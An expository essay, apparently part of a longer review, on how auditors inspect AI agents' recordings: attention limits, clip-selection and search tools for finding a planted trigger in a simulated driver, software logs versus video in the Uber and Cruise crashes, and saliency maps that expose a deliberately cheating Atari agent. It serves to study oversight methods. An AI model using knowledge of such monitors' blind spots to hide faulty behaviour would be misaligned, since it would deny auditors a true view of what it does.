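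The laboratory figures probably overstate the problem for audits. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback makes the shift larger, and auditors rarely get immediate feedback on their verdicts. They also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published. An auditor can also rewatch a clip, unlike a driver who sees it for a third of a second. Still, expertise doesn't seem to protect people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too.

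One remedy is to mix in extra bad cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. For an audit, this would mean adding batches of episodes with known verdicts, which would take up some of the reviewers' time.

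Lapses of attention may also be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering, as the title of their paper indicates (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If that is right, shorter sessions might help more than adding more bad episodes.

Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for long periods, also supports shorter sessions. In the 1940s and 1950s, Norman Mackworth had operators watch a simulated radar display for occasional signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within half an hour, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. *Underload on the Road* reports that most of the typical decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. *Vigilance Decrement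 and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

The decline is probably smaller for an auditor judging a series of 25-second episodes than for a radar operator, who can miss a signal for good by looking away. The auditor can pause and rewind, and has to give a verdict on every clip. The decline is more of a concern for someone watching hours of continuous footage in case something happens.

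### Agreement and time

In several recent studies, two or more people judged the same robot recordings. The annotators in *RoboLineage* (2026) saw both the video and the robot's logs. They agreed in 97% of episodes on whether the robot had succeeded, and in 91% on the main phase in which it failed.

People agree less when they have to judge quality. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators watched 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings and picked the better performance. They were unanimous for 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other, which means any two annotators agreed about 86% of the time on average. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so kappa was roughly 0.7. In two-thirds of the pairs, both robots had succeeded or both had failed, so the annotators often had to compare details such as smoothness.

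A detailed rubric can make quality easier to judge. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful episodes as high, medium or low quality, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. Their rubric based parts of the judgement on counts. For example, when the robot had to move one object near another, a medium grade allowed at most one collision or one drop.

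High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because two people watching the 2017 robot from the same camera would both have wrongly seen a grasp.

In the referee study by Spitz and colleagues, referees judged 60 clips in about 20 minutes, or 20 seconds each. The clips averaged 7.7 seconds, which left about 12 seconds for deciding and for breaks. If reviewers of robot video also needed 12 seconds beyond the viewing time, a 25-second episode would take roughly 40 seconds to judge from one camera and a minute and a half from three, without replays. This estimate is rough because the referees knew what kind of incident to expect and didn't have to explain their decisions.

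Labelling an episode in detail takes longer. Robotics Center's *Why Annotation Matters*, a vendor's guide, suggests allowing four to eight minutes for a two-armed robot, including marking what each arm does and when, but gives no measurements to support this. An auditor explaining a failure might need about as long, particularly if the cause is hard to see and they have to replay the video several times.

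## Choosing which moments of a recording to watch

An auditor can watch a 25-second robot episode from start to finish. Watching everything is impractical when a recording runs for hours, or when finding the cause of a fault requires comparing many episodes. In those cases, the auditor can let a program pick the moments worth watching, or can search the recordings for a particular situation.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) compared the two approaches on a simulated highway driver with a deliberately planted fault. Viewers see a four-lane road from above, with lane 1 at the top of the screen. Two policies control the agent's car. The first drives normally. The second takes over once the car is in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and it tries to cause collisions. The auditor has to find what triggers the switch. Footage of one crash isn't enough, because the trigger could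 be the lane, the speed, the position of the other cars or a recent lane change.

### Letting a program pick the moments

For the first approach, Amitai and colleagues used the algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018) introduced in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It relies on the agent's action values. The action value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

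I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A state is important, in other words, if a wrong move there would cost the agent a lot. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each state.
2. It keeps a state if the summary still has room, or if the state is more important than the least important one already kept, which it then replaces.
3. It adds context, so that the viewer sees a clip and not a single frame. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a clip had 40 states: 29 before the important one, the state itself and 10 after it.
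4. It ignores the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.

Suppose the summary has room for two clips, and the driver reaches the three states below in order, far enough apart that the spacing rule doesn't affect which clips are chosen. The action values are made up.

| State | Slow down | Speed up | Change lanes | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow car ahead | 8 | −10 | 6 | 18 |
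| Car alongside | 7 | 6 | −2 | 9 |

The first two states go straight into the summary. The state with the car alongside then scores 9, higher than the open road's 0.5, so it replaces the open road. If the open road was the trigger, the summary no longer shows it.

The open road scores low because the normal policy's values assume that normal driving will continue, and on an empty road nearly any action is fine. Those values contain no information about the second policy. After the switch, the car heads towards other traffic and importance rises, so the summary may well show the near-collision. It will show the trigger only if that came shortly before. People who used HIGHLIGHTS in the study complained about exactly this: the clips tended to show moments close to a crash, without always including what set it off. (The real trigger would probably score higher than the open road does here, since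 swerving into a neighbouring car is costly.)

Changing the formula doesn't necessarily help. *I Don't Think So* (2021) subtracts the second-best action value instead of the worst, so a terrible action that the agent would never take no longer affects the score. In the example, the scores become 0.2, 2 and 1, and the open road still doesn't score highest. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such importance measures tend to highlight extreme behaviour, where the agent risks doing very badly. They therefore suit an auditor worried about crashes, but not one looking for a mild fault.

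Amir and Amir also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant designed to avoid filling the summary with similar clips. It compares a new state only with the most similar state already kept. If the car alongside most resembles the slow car ahead, it is left out because its score of 9 is below 18, and the open road stays in. However, the result depends on the order. If the open road had come last, it would have been compared with whichever of the other two it resembled more and left out, since both have higher scores.

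HIGHLIGHTS works fairly well for judging overall skill. Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of Ms. Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and asked them to choose the better of two. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when the agents differed most, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early.

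People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, they were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

### Searching the recordings

ASQ-IT lets the auditor describe the clips they want to watch. Beforehand, a program runs the driver many times and labels every frame with simple facts, such as "lane 1" or "behind another car". An expert chooses which facts to include. The auditor then uses drop-down menus to set how a clip should start and end, and what should stay the same or change in between. The highway menus allow 30,000 queries.

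For example, an auditor might want clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and stays behind a car until it gets there. ASQ-IT turns this into a formula in a logic for finite sequences:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X (behind U lane 4)

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". The auditor never has to see the formula.

To find a match, the program reads the labels forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then reads backwards to find where that clip starts. Suppose the car is in lane 1 in frames 1 and 2, then in lanes 2, 3 and 4 in frames 3, 4 and 5, with another car ahead of it from frame 2 onwards. The forward search stops at frame 5 and the backward search at frame 2, so the auditor gets frames 2 to 5. The search then continues from frame 6. The search reads each frame at most twice and took about 0.2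 seconds on average, or under two seconds including preparing the query and making the video.

ASQ-IT searches only recordings of what the driver has already done. One participant in the fault-finding study added a harder end state to challenge the driver and see whether it would crash, and the interviewer had to explain that a query doesn't give the driver a task. If no recording matches, the driver may avoid the situation, or the situation may never have come up.

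Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. They gave 40 people recruited online about ten minutes of training, then asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Nearly all the errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the condition between start and end. Accuracy was much higher than the 45% reported earlier for people judging whether formal rules guaranteed a win, but picking a matching description is an easier task.

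### Looking for the trigger

For the fault-finding study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, which returned up to four randomly chosen matching clips at a time and could load more. Five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which offered 40 clips in order of importance. Each student worked alongside the first author and thought aloud. Sessions took 45 minutes on average, including instructions and a questionnaire.

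In the elimination task, the students had to choose the trigger from four options. The driver was milder, with a second policy that only preferred the top lane. All eight ASQ-IT users found the right answer, and six found it obvious as soon as they searched for it. The HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't choose which clips they saw, and mostly picked the trigger they had seen most often. Amitai and colleagues don't report how many HIGHLIGHTS users were right, so it's unclear how much searching helped.

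The next task used the driver that tries to crash. The students learned what the fault was, watched two clips containing both the trigger and the change in behaviour, and suggested possible triggers. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users suggested the right one, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The students then used their tools to test their suggestions. By the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger, but only one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users did. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had switched from the right answer to a partly correct one.

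One successful ASQ-IT user's session suggests why. This student suspected either "lane 2 and above another car" or just "above another car". When the student searched for the first combination, the cars seemed to lose control. The student then looked for cars above another car in other lanes, and checked whether lane 2 alone was enough. Those searches could rule out an explanation. HIGHLIGHTS users could not request such cases, and one complained that seeing the same behaviour repeatedly would not help to refute anything.

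That student spent 9 minutes learning the tool, 13 on the elimination task, 5 suggesting triggers and 8 testing them, and used seven queries and 28 clips. The 13 minutes on the second driver were close to the 8 to 12 that reviewers needed for a short text log, but the student already knew what the fault looked like.

ASQ-IT users watched 30 clips on average during testing, and HIGHLIGHTS users watched 47. More viewing didn't reliably help the HIGHLIGHTS group. One user watched 108 clips, which must have included repeats, and still found only part of the trigger. Among ASQ-IT users, the four who succeeded watched 39 on average, compared with 21 for the four who failed, so some may have failed because they stopped too early.

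### What thirteen people can show

Four of the eight students using ASQ-IT found the trigger, compared with one of the five using the other tool. This is weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better. If the same five students would have found the trigger with either tool, random assignment would put at least four of them in the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time. The study is also too small to give a usable error rate. With four successes out of eight, the true success rate for ASQ-IT could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

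The change in scores from the first suggestions to the final answer looks more convincing. Amitai and colleagues gave 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several guesses, 1 for a partial answer and 0 for an unrelated one. Scores rose by about 0.9 on average with ASQ-IT and fell by 0.6 with HIGHLIGHTS. If the 13 score changes were shuffled at random between the two groups, the HIGHLIGHTS group would do this badly only about 3.5% of the time. But that group started at an average of 2.0, compared with 1.0 for ASQ-IT, so its scores had more room to fall. The final answer also had to be a single trigger, so anyone who started with 2 points could not keep that score.

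The setup also favoured ASQ-IT because Amitai and colleagues defined the trigger by lane and position relative to another car, exactly the facts that the menus offered. If the trigger had been driving above a certain speed, no query could have described it, and an auditor might have mistaken something in the menus for the trigger. The interviewer had also helped design ASQ-IT. Amitai and colleagues argue that any influence from the interviewer applied equally to both groups, but an interviewer who knows which tool is new may encourage its users more without meaning to.

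The study is still useful for seeing how people work. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first ideas, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The recorded sessions show what users searched for and why they changed their minds.

### Starting without a suspicion

An auditor can watch a summary without knowing what to look for, because the importance formula has already selected the moments to show. To search a recording, the auditor needs something to search for. The students in the fault-finding study always had this, either as four options or as two clips of the fault. None of them had to discover that the driver was faulty, so the study can't show how well searching works for an auditor with no leads.

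The first suspicion doesn't have to be right, though. One ASQ-IT user first thought the green car was speeding up to catch faster cars, but found the correct trigger after nine queries and 72 clips. If an automatic check has flagged an episode, it usually indicates a time or a broken rule, which may be enough for a first query.

Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then searching for details. This seems sensible, but the overview would still omit faults in states that the agent rates as unimportant. Adding some random clips could reveal those faults. If the auditor has an older driver known to be sound, they could also use the main method in *I Don't Think So*, which picks clips around states where two agents would act differently. The two drivers would start to differ at the trigger, so the clips would probably include it.

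### Comparisons with watching everything

None of these experiments compares a summary with a full replay. Amir and Amir's opening clips were no longer than their summaries. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) included a condition with one continuous sequence, but it lasted at most about 19 seconds.

*FastPerson* (2024) directly compared watching full lecture videos with watching summaries. Summaries cut average viewing time by 53% for both lectures tested, from 1,003 to 469 seconds and from 1,352 to 634 seconds. People answered 70% and 63% of the questions correctly after the full videos, and 71% and 67% after the summaries. *FastPerson* describes the level of understanding as identical, while *AI-Guided Learning* (2026), which reports the same viewing times, claims only that there was no statistically significant difference. The second claim is safer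 because individual scores varied widely, so a real loss could have gone unnoticed. A lecture quiz also probably covers the main points, which a summary is designed to keep, while an auditor may need a moment that looked unimportant.

A written summary is another way to avoid watching everything. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to summarise 50 episodes of an agent moving through a simple grid world, and compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Of 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when people had to match a summary to one of three short videos, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. The model had only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, along with its rewards, so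 any reasons it gave were guesses.

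## Recorded system state against camera video in two driving crashes

The clips and summaries described above mostly show an agent's behaviour from the outside. Self-driving cars also record what their software detected and predicted, and after two serious crashes, in 2018 and 2023, investigators compared those records with camera video. In the first case, the pedestrian became visible in the video later than a person at the scene could have seen her. In the second, the clips that staff first watched ended too early. These crashes are poor evidence of how well current cars drive, but few other incidents allow such a close comparison between software records and video.

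### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes footage from two forward-facing cameras. In both, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Her shoes appear first, then the bicycle's wheel rims.

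Someone who had only this footage could easily conclude that she came out of the dark too late for anyone to stop. A rough calculation seems to support this. The distance a driver needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time the driver takes to react, and a is the deceleration. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, and Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity. That gives a braking distance of about 70 feet. In a report that Cruise (2024) released after the San Francisco crash, the engineering firm Exponent puts reaction times to unexpected hazards at night at two to three seconds. The driver would therefore need about 200 to 265 feet to react and stop, but the car was only about 125 feet away two seconds before impact.

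The car's own records start much earlier. The table sets the software's classifications beside what the front cameras showed.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Front camera video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Not visible |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Not visible |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Not visible |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Not visible |
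| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Not visible |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Not visible |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Becomes visible at about 2 seconds |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Visible |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Visible; looks towards the car at about 1 second |
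| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Visible |

The car was 350 feet from the pedestrian when its radar first detected her. A driver who had started to react then could have stopped, even with a three-second reaction time, though a driver might have waited a little before braking because she was still in the turning lanes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least reduce the force of the impact.

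The video was also darker than the real scene. Four days after the crash, police repeated the approach at the same time of night, with an officer in similar dark clothing standing with a bicycle near the edge of the road. The officer driving could see her from 637 feet away. The test did not reproduce the exact positions of the car and pedestrian, but NTSB investigators who visited the site also found visibility considerably better than in the footage.

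So the video could not show that nobody could have seen the pedestrian in time. It also could not show whether the software had detected her, because the radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) don't depend on street lighting. A viewer who assumed the system detected her when she appeared on screen would have been wrong by 3.6 seconds.

The labels explain why early detection didn't help. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. An unknown object had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account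 for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software held back braking for one second to guard against false alarms and gave no warning during that time. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices contributing. Investigators used three other records to find out what she was doing. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down from about six seconds until about one second before impact, but her phone was out of view. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route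 and let her report unusual events, but its log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Investigators could check her explanation against the log, and auditors can do the same when an AI agent explains its actions in words.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response, and the firm reconstructed what staff had seen and when.

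Within minutes, staff had a 14-second video. It showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her in front of the Cruise car, but ended before the car dragged her. At 10:04 p.m., about 35 minutes after the crash, Cruise made a 21-second version for the media by slowing down the same footage. Staff later cut versions of 4 and 12 seconds, but Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that they showed either to regulators.

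The short clips were good evidence that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, which early news stories had left out. But at 12:16 a.m., communications staff drafted a statement telling reporters that the Cruise car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. The clips couldn't support that claim because they didn't show what the car did after the impact.

The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m. The system notified staff only after it had processed the rest of the car's data, so they didn't receive a link until 6:28 a.m., nine hours after the crash. Before the link arrived, an engineer had studied a computer-generated replay of the car's movement and other technical data, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath. At 12:05 p.m., the engineering and safety teams presented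 a chart of the car's movements that showed it driving forward after the collision.

Even the full video did not always make clear what had happened. The same engineer played it in a meeting with the mayor's office that morning. A vice president watching it noticed that the car had moved again, but not that it was dragging the pedestrian. Only one of the nine pictures showed the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video, so the oversight may have been due to both the display and the viewer. In several meetings with officials, Cruise staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. An auditor who passes on a recording should at least name the camera and the moment that matter.

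Some of Cruise's failures were unrelated to displays. Communications staff continued into the afternoon to give reporters the statement about the complete stop, after senior colleagues had learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

### Why the Cruise car moved again

The full video showed that the car moved again, but it was consistent with at least two explanations. The software might have failed to detect the collision, or it might have detected it and chosen the wrong response. Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, used the car's records to decide between them.

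The software detected a collision and worked out where the impact had occurred from the position of the object it had been tracking just before contact. By then the pedestrian was lying in the road, and the lidar sensors used for this purpose could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

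The car was already in that lane, but the stored map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop. About 1.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, the car started moving again and reached 7.7 mph. A wheel check then detected that the left rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, and the car stopped for good about 8.8 seconds after the impact.

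The labels in the two crashes also show that an auditor needs to know the software to interpret such records. In both cars, the classification of the pedestrian became unstable before impact. In Tempe, the changes were central to the failure because each one erased her past positions. In San Francisco, according to Exponent, they did not contribute to the car moving again, since the software used the same collision response for pedestrians as for other non-vehicle objects. A plot of the labels would look alarming in both cases, and an auditor could not tell from the plot alone in which crash the changes mattered.

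Exponent also found that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. To avoid her, it would have had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. An attentive human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

### Time series and overhead maps

The simplest state visualization is a time series, which plots a recorded quantity against time. Exponent stacked three of these plots for the six seconds after the collision: the speed of each wheel, the traction control status, and the car's degraded state, a code for how much driving ability it had left after a fault. The plots share a time axis, so a reader can see that traction control became active at 3.8 seconds and the degraded state changed at 5.8 seconds.

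For this to work, the logger has to save each quantity with a time from the same clock, and often enough to catch brief events. The Cruise car's first stop lasted about 0.05 seconds. A logger that saved the speed ten times a second could miss it, and the plot would show the car slowing down and speeding up again without stopping. To be sure of catching a stop that short, the logger would need to save the speed at least 20 times a second.

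The reader also has to know how Cruise's scales work. A higher number on its scale for degraded states means that the car has less driving ability left, but a lower number on its scale for collisions means a greater risk of injury. An auditor who assumed that higher was always worse would misread the collision plot.

An overhead map shows the car, the objects it has detected and their predicted paths. Exponent's engineers used Cruise's Webviz tool to step through such views frame by frame alongside the camera images. The logger must save each object's position, speed, label and predicted path at every step, and an identifying number so readers can tell whether two detections are the same object. It must also save the road map the software was using.

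Overhead maps are easier to understand than a stack of curves, but an empty space on one means only that the software was not tracking anything there. While the Cruise car was dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, its software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. A map of tracked objects would have shown nobody under the car, even though the left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The reverse happened in Tempe, where the recorded state included a pedestrian who was not yet visible in the video.

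A mistake in the stored road map can also be hard to notice, because the overhead view may use the same map as its background. An auditor would have to compare the lane edges in the overhead view with those in a camera image to find an error like the one in San Francisco.

### Value estimates and maps of latent states

Agents trained with rewards, such as many game-playing programs, often have another quantity worth plotting, the value of a state. It is like the action values that HIGHLIGHTS uses, except that the agent follows its usual policy from the first action:

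V(s_t) = E[r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …]

E means the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. A plot of the network's estimate of V over time can show when the agent's prospects got worse, at least according to that estimate.

Suppose a driving agent's total future reward is 10 if it drives safely and −100 if it crashes. If the network's estimate corresponds to a 20% chance of a crash, the value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12. An auditor who sees the curve fall from 10 to −12 knows which moment to examine, but not whether a pedestrian, a lorry or a wet road caused the fall. Reward bars, which split the estimate by type of reward, can help narrow down the cause. The estimate can also be wrong. An agent that predicted the pedestrian's path as badly as Uber's software did might have a flat curve until about a second before impact.

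To plot the values, the auditor needs either the estimates or the saved network and all its inputs. The auditor also needs to know the reward scheme, since a drop of 22 points is serious in the example above but trivial if a normal episode earns 50,000.

A map of latent states is meant to show how the network represents different situations. The latent state at each moment might be a vector of 512 numbers. A program reduces each vector to two numbers and plots it as a point, so moments the network represents similarly should appear close together. If a flagged episode suddenly enters a region with no normal episodes, or passes through one full of earlier crashes, the auditor has reason to look more closely.

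Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the two directions in which the vectors vary most and discards the rest. If those two directions account for 40% of the variation, points that look close on the map may be far apart in the discarded directions. Other methods preserve neighbourhoods better but distort the distances between groups. The reader therefore needs some statistical training, and even then can see only that the network represents two situations similarly, not what they have in common.

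These maps also need the most storage of the four. At 20 steps a second, a 25-second episode produces 500 vectors, or 256,000 numbers. One episode is of little use alone, so the logger needs to save vectors from many others. They must all come from the same version of the network, because retraining can change what each number represents.

### What nobody recorded

A plot can show only what someone chose to record. The Tempe car had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which had its own module for recording activity. Uber's software switched that system off whenever the software was driving, so the module had nothing to record. Uber's own system kept a detailed log, but a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

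Investigators also had to rely on the companies to supply and display the data. In Tempe, Uber provided a summary of the events and a playback of the sensor data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the driving system consisted of one NTSB investigator, one representative of Uber and one of Volvo. Data from Volvo's separate control modules matched Uber's data on the car's motion, but investigators had no second record of how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. Exponent likewise worked from data that Cruise supplied and cautioned that it could not guarantee the data was complete.

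Missing records also limited the investigation of Cruise's staff. By 2:23 a.m., the company's incident database held a contractor's photographs of the scene, some showing a trail of blood behind the car. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. on. The database logged who had opened it but not which photographs they viewed, so Quinn Emanuel could not establish who had seen the evidence of dragging.

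Both investigations took far longer than an auditor could spend on a flagged episode. The NTSB adopted its final report 20 months after the Uber crash, although it also examined the company's management and state regulation. Exponent's report is dated ten weeks after the San Francisco crash, and its work included a multi-day inspection at Cruise and frequent conversations with the engineers who had built the system. These periods are calendar time, not hours of work. A first reading of the records can be much quicker. The Cruise engineer, who already knew the system well, posted a largely correct account just over six hours after the crash.

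Early readings may need small corrections. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarises the NTSB's first findings, puts the first detection of the Tempe pedestrian at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. The final figures were 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. These corrections don't change the main finding that the system had detected her well before she appeared on video.

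An auditor who can influence what the logger saves should ask for the raw sensor inputs and the exact software version, as well as the quantities that seem useful at the time. If an unexpected question comes up later, engineers can rerun the software on the same inputs and calculate what they didn't record.

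## Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Engineers who have saved an agent's inputs and its network can alter an input slightly, run the network again and see whether the output changes. Many saliency maps are made by repeating this across an image. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have mostly tried these maps on old Atari games, so most of the evidence comes from simple screens with a few moving objects.

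### Blurring a patch and running the policy again

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that many later studies use. It takes one frame of a game and repeats these steps for patches all over it:

1. Blur the patch and leave the rest of the frame sharp.
2. Run the policy on the altered frame.
3. Compare the output with the output for the original frame.
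4. Colour the patch more brightly the more the output changed.

Suppose I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades to zero around it. The altered frame, pixel by pixel, is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might react to.

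The policy network produces one number for each action, and a higher number makes the action more likely. The saliency of the patch is

S = ½ Σ (u_a − u′_a)²

Here u_a is the number for action a with the original frame, u′_a is the number with the altered frame, and the sum covers all actions. The table shows the calculation with made-up numbers for a frame of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

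| Blurred patch | Left | Stay | Right | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | |
| Ball | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Empty corner | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| Displayed score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The calculation for the ball is ½ × (0.5² + 0² + 1.0²) = 0.625. Blurring the ball changes the most likely action from right to left, while blurring the corner has almost no effect.

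Blurring the displayed score raises all three numbers by 1, which would make it the brightest patch on this map. But the action probabilities depend only on the differences between the numbers, so the agent would play exactly as before. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw numbers because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues criticise this saliency measure for combining changes to all the actions. In their experiment, chess players solved fewer puzzles with such maps than with none.

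Making the maps takes a lot of computing. Greydanus and colleagues used frames of 80 by 80 pixels and scored one patch every five pixels, which takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame and over half a million for a video of 2,000 frames. The same runs give a second map of how much each patch affects the network's estimate of future reward.

Gradient-based maps use calculus to estimate how much a very slight change in each pixel would change the output. Relevance-propagation maps divide up the output, working backwards layer by layer until every pixel has a share.

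### Finding a planted fault

The best-known evidence that saliency maps help people comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues gave agents a way to cheat. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, and the brightness of these pixels indicated the move an expert agent would make. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints. For a control set, they filled the same pixels with random values, so those agents had to use the game itself. Both sets scored at least as well as typical human players, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

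They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without maps, 11 students thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and with maps 18 did. When asked what the cheating agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% (21 students) said the ball after the plain videos. With the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. (The two figures are the same by coincidence.)

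This is a real improvement, but 13 of the 31 students still didn't pick the control agent after seeing the maps. Some still thought the cheating agent mainly used the ball, because in some frames the maps lit up both the ball and the hints. All the students saw the plain videos before the maps, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the improvement could have come from a second look.

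The fault was also unusually easy to find with a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues had planted it, and it was visible in a strip of the screen separate from the game, so the students only had to notice that the bright area was in an odd place.

Many faults don't correspond to any particular place on the screen. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to test explanation methods on several planted faults, including an agent that gives too little weight to later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is five steps away then counts for 10 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.02, while a treasure worth 1 that is one step away counts for 0.3, so the agent goes for the smaller treasure. A saliency map might highlight that treasure, but it might do the same for a healthy agent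 that was about to collect it.

### Predicting Ms. Pac-Man's next move

Maps helped less when people had to predict what an agent would do. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested a version that works with whole objects. A program finds each object on the screen, paints over it with the background colour, and calculates

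w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value of the chosen move, and s_o is the same frame without the object. If removing a ghost raises the value of moving right, w is negative, and the ghost counts against that move. The sign is useful because a blur map shows only the size of an influence.

Iyer and colleagues first checked whether 40 people could connect the maps to the game. They watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man twice, then saw three maps and said whether they came from that clip. The participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did better in the second half of the test, so practice probably helped.

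The participants then watched new clips that stopped just before an important move, and predicted the move. One group saw three maps from the end of the clip and the other saw three ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

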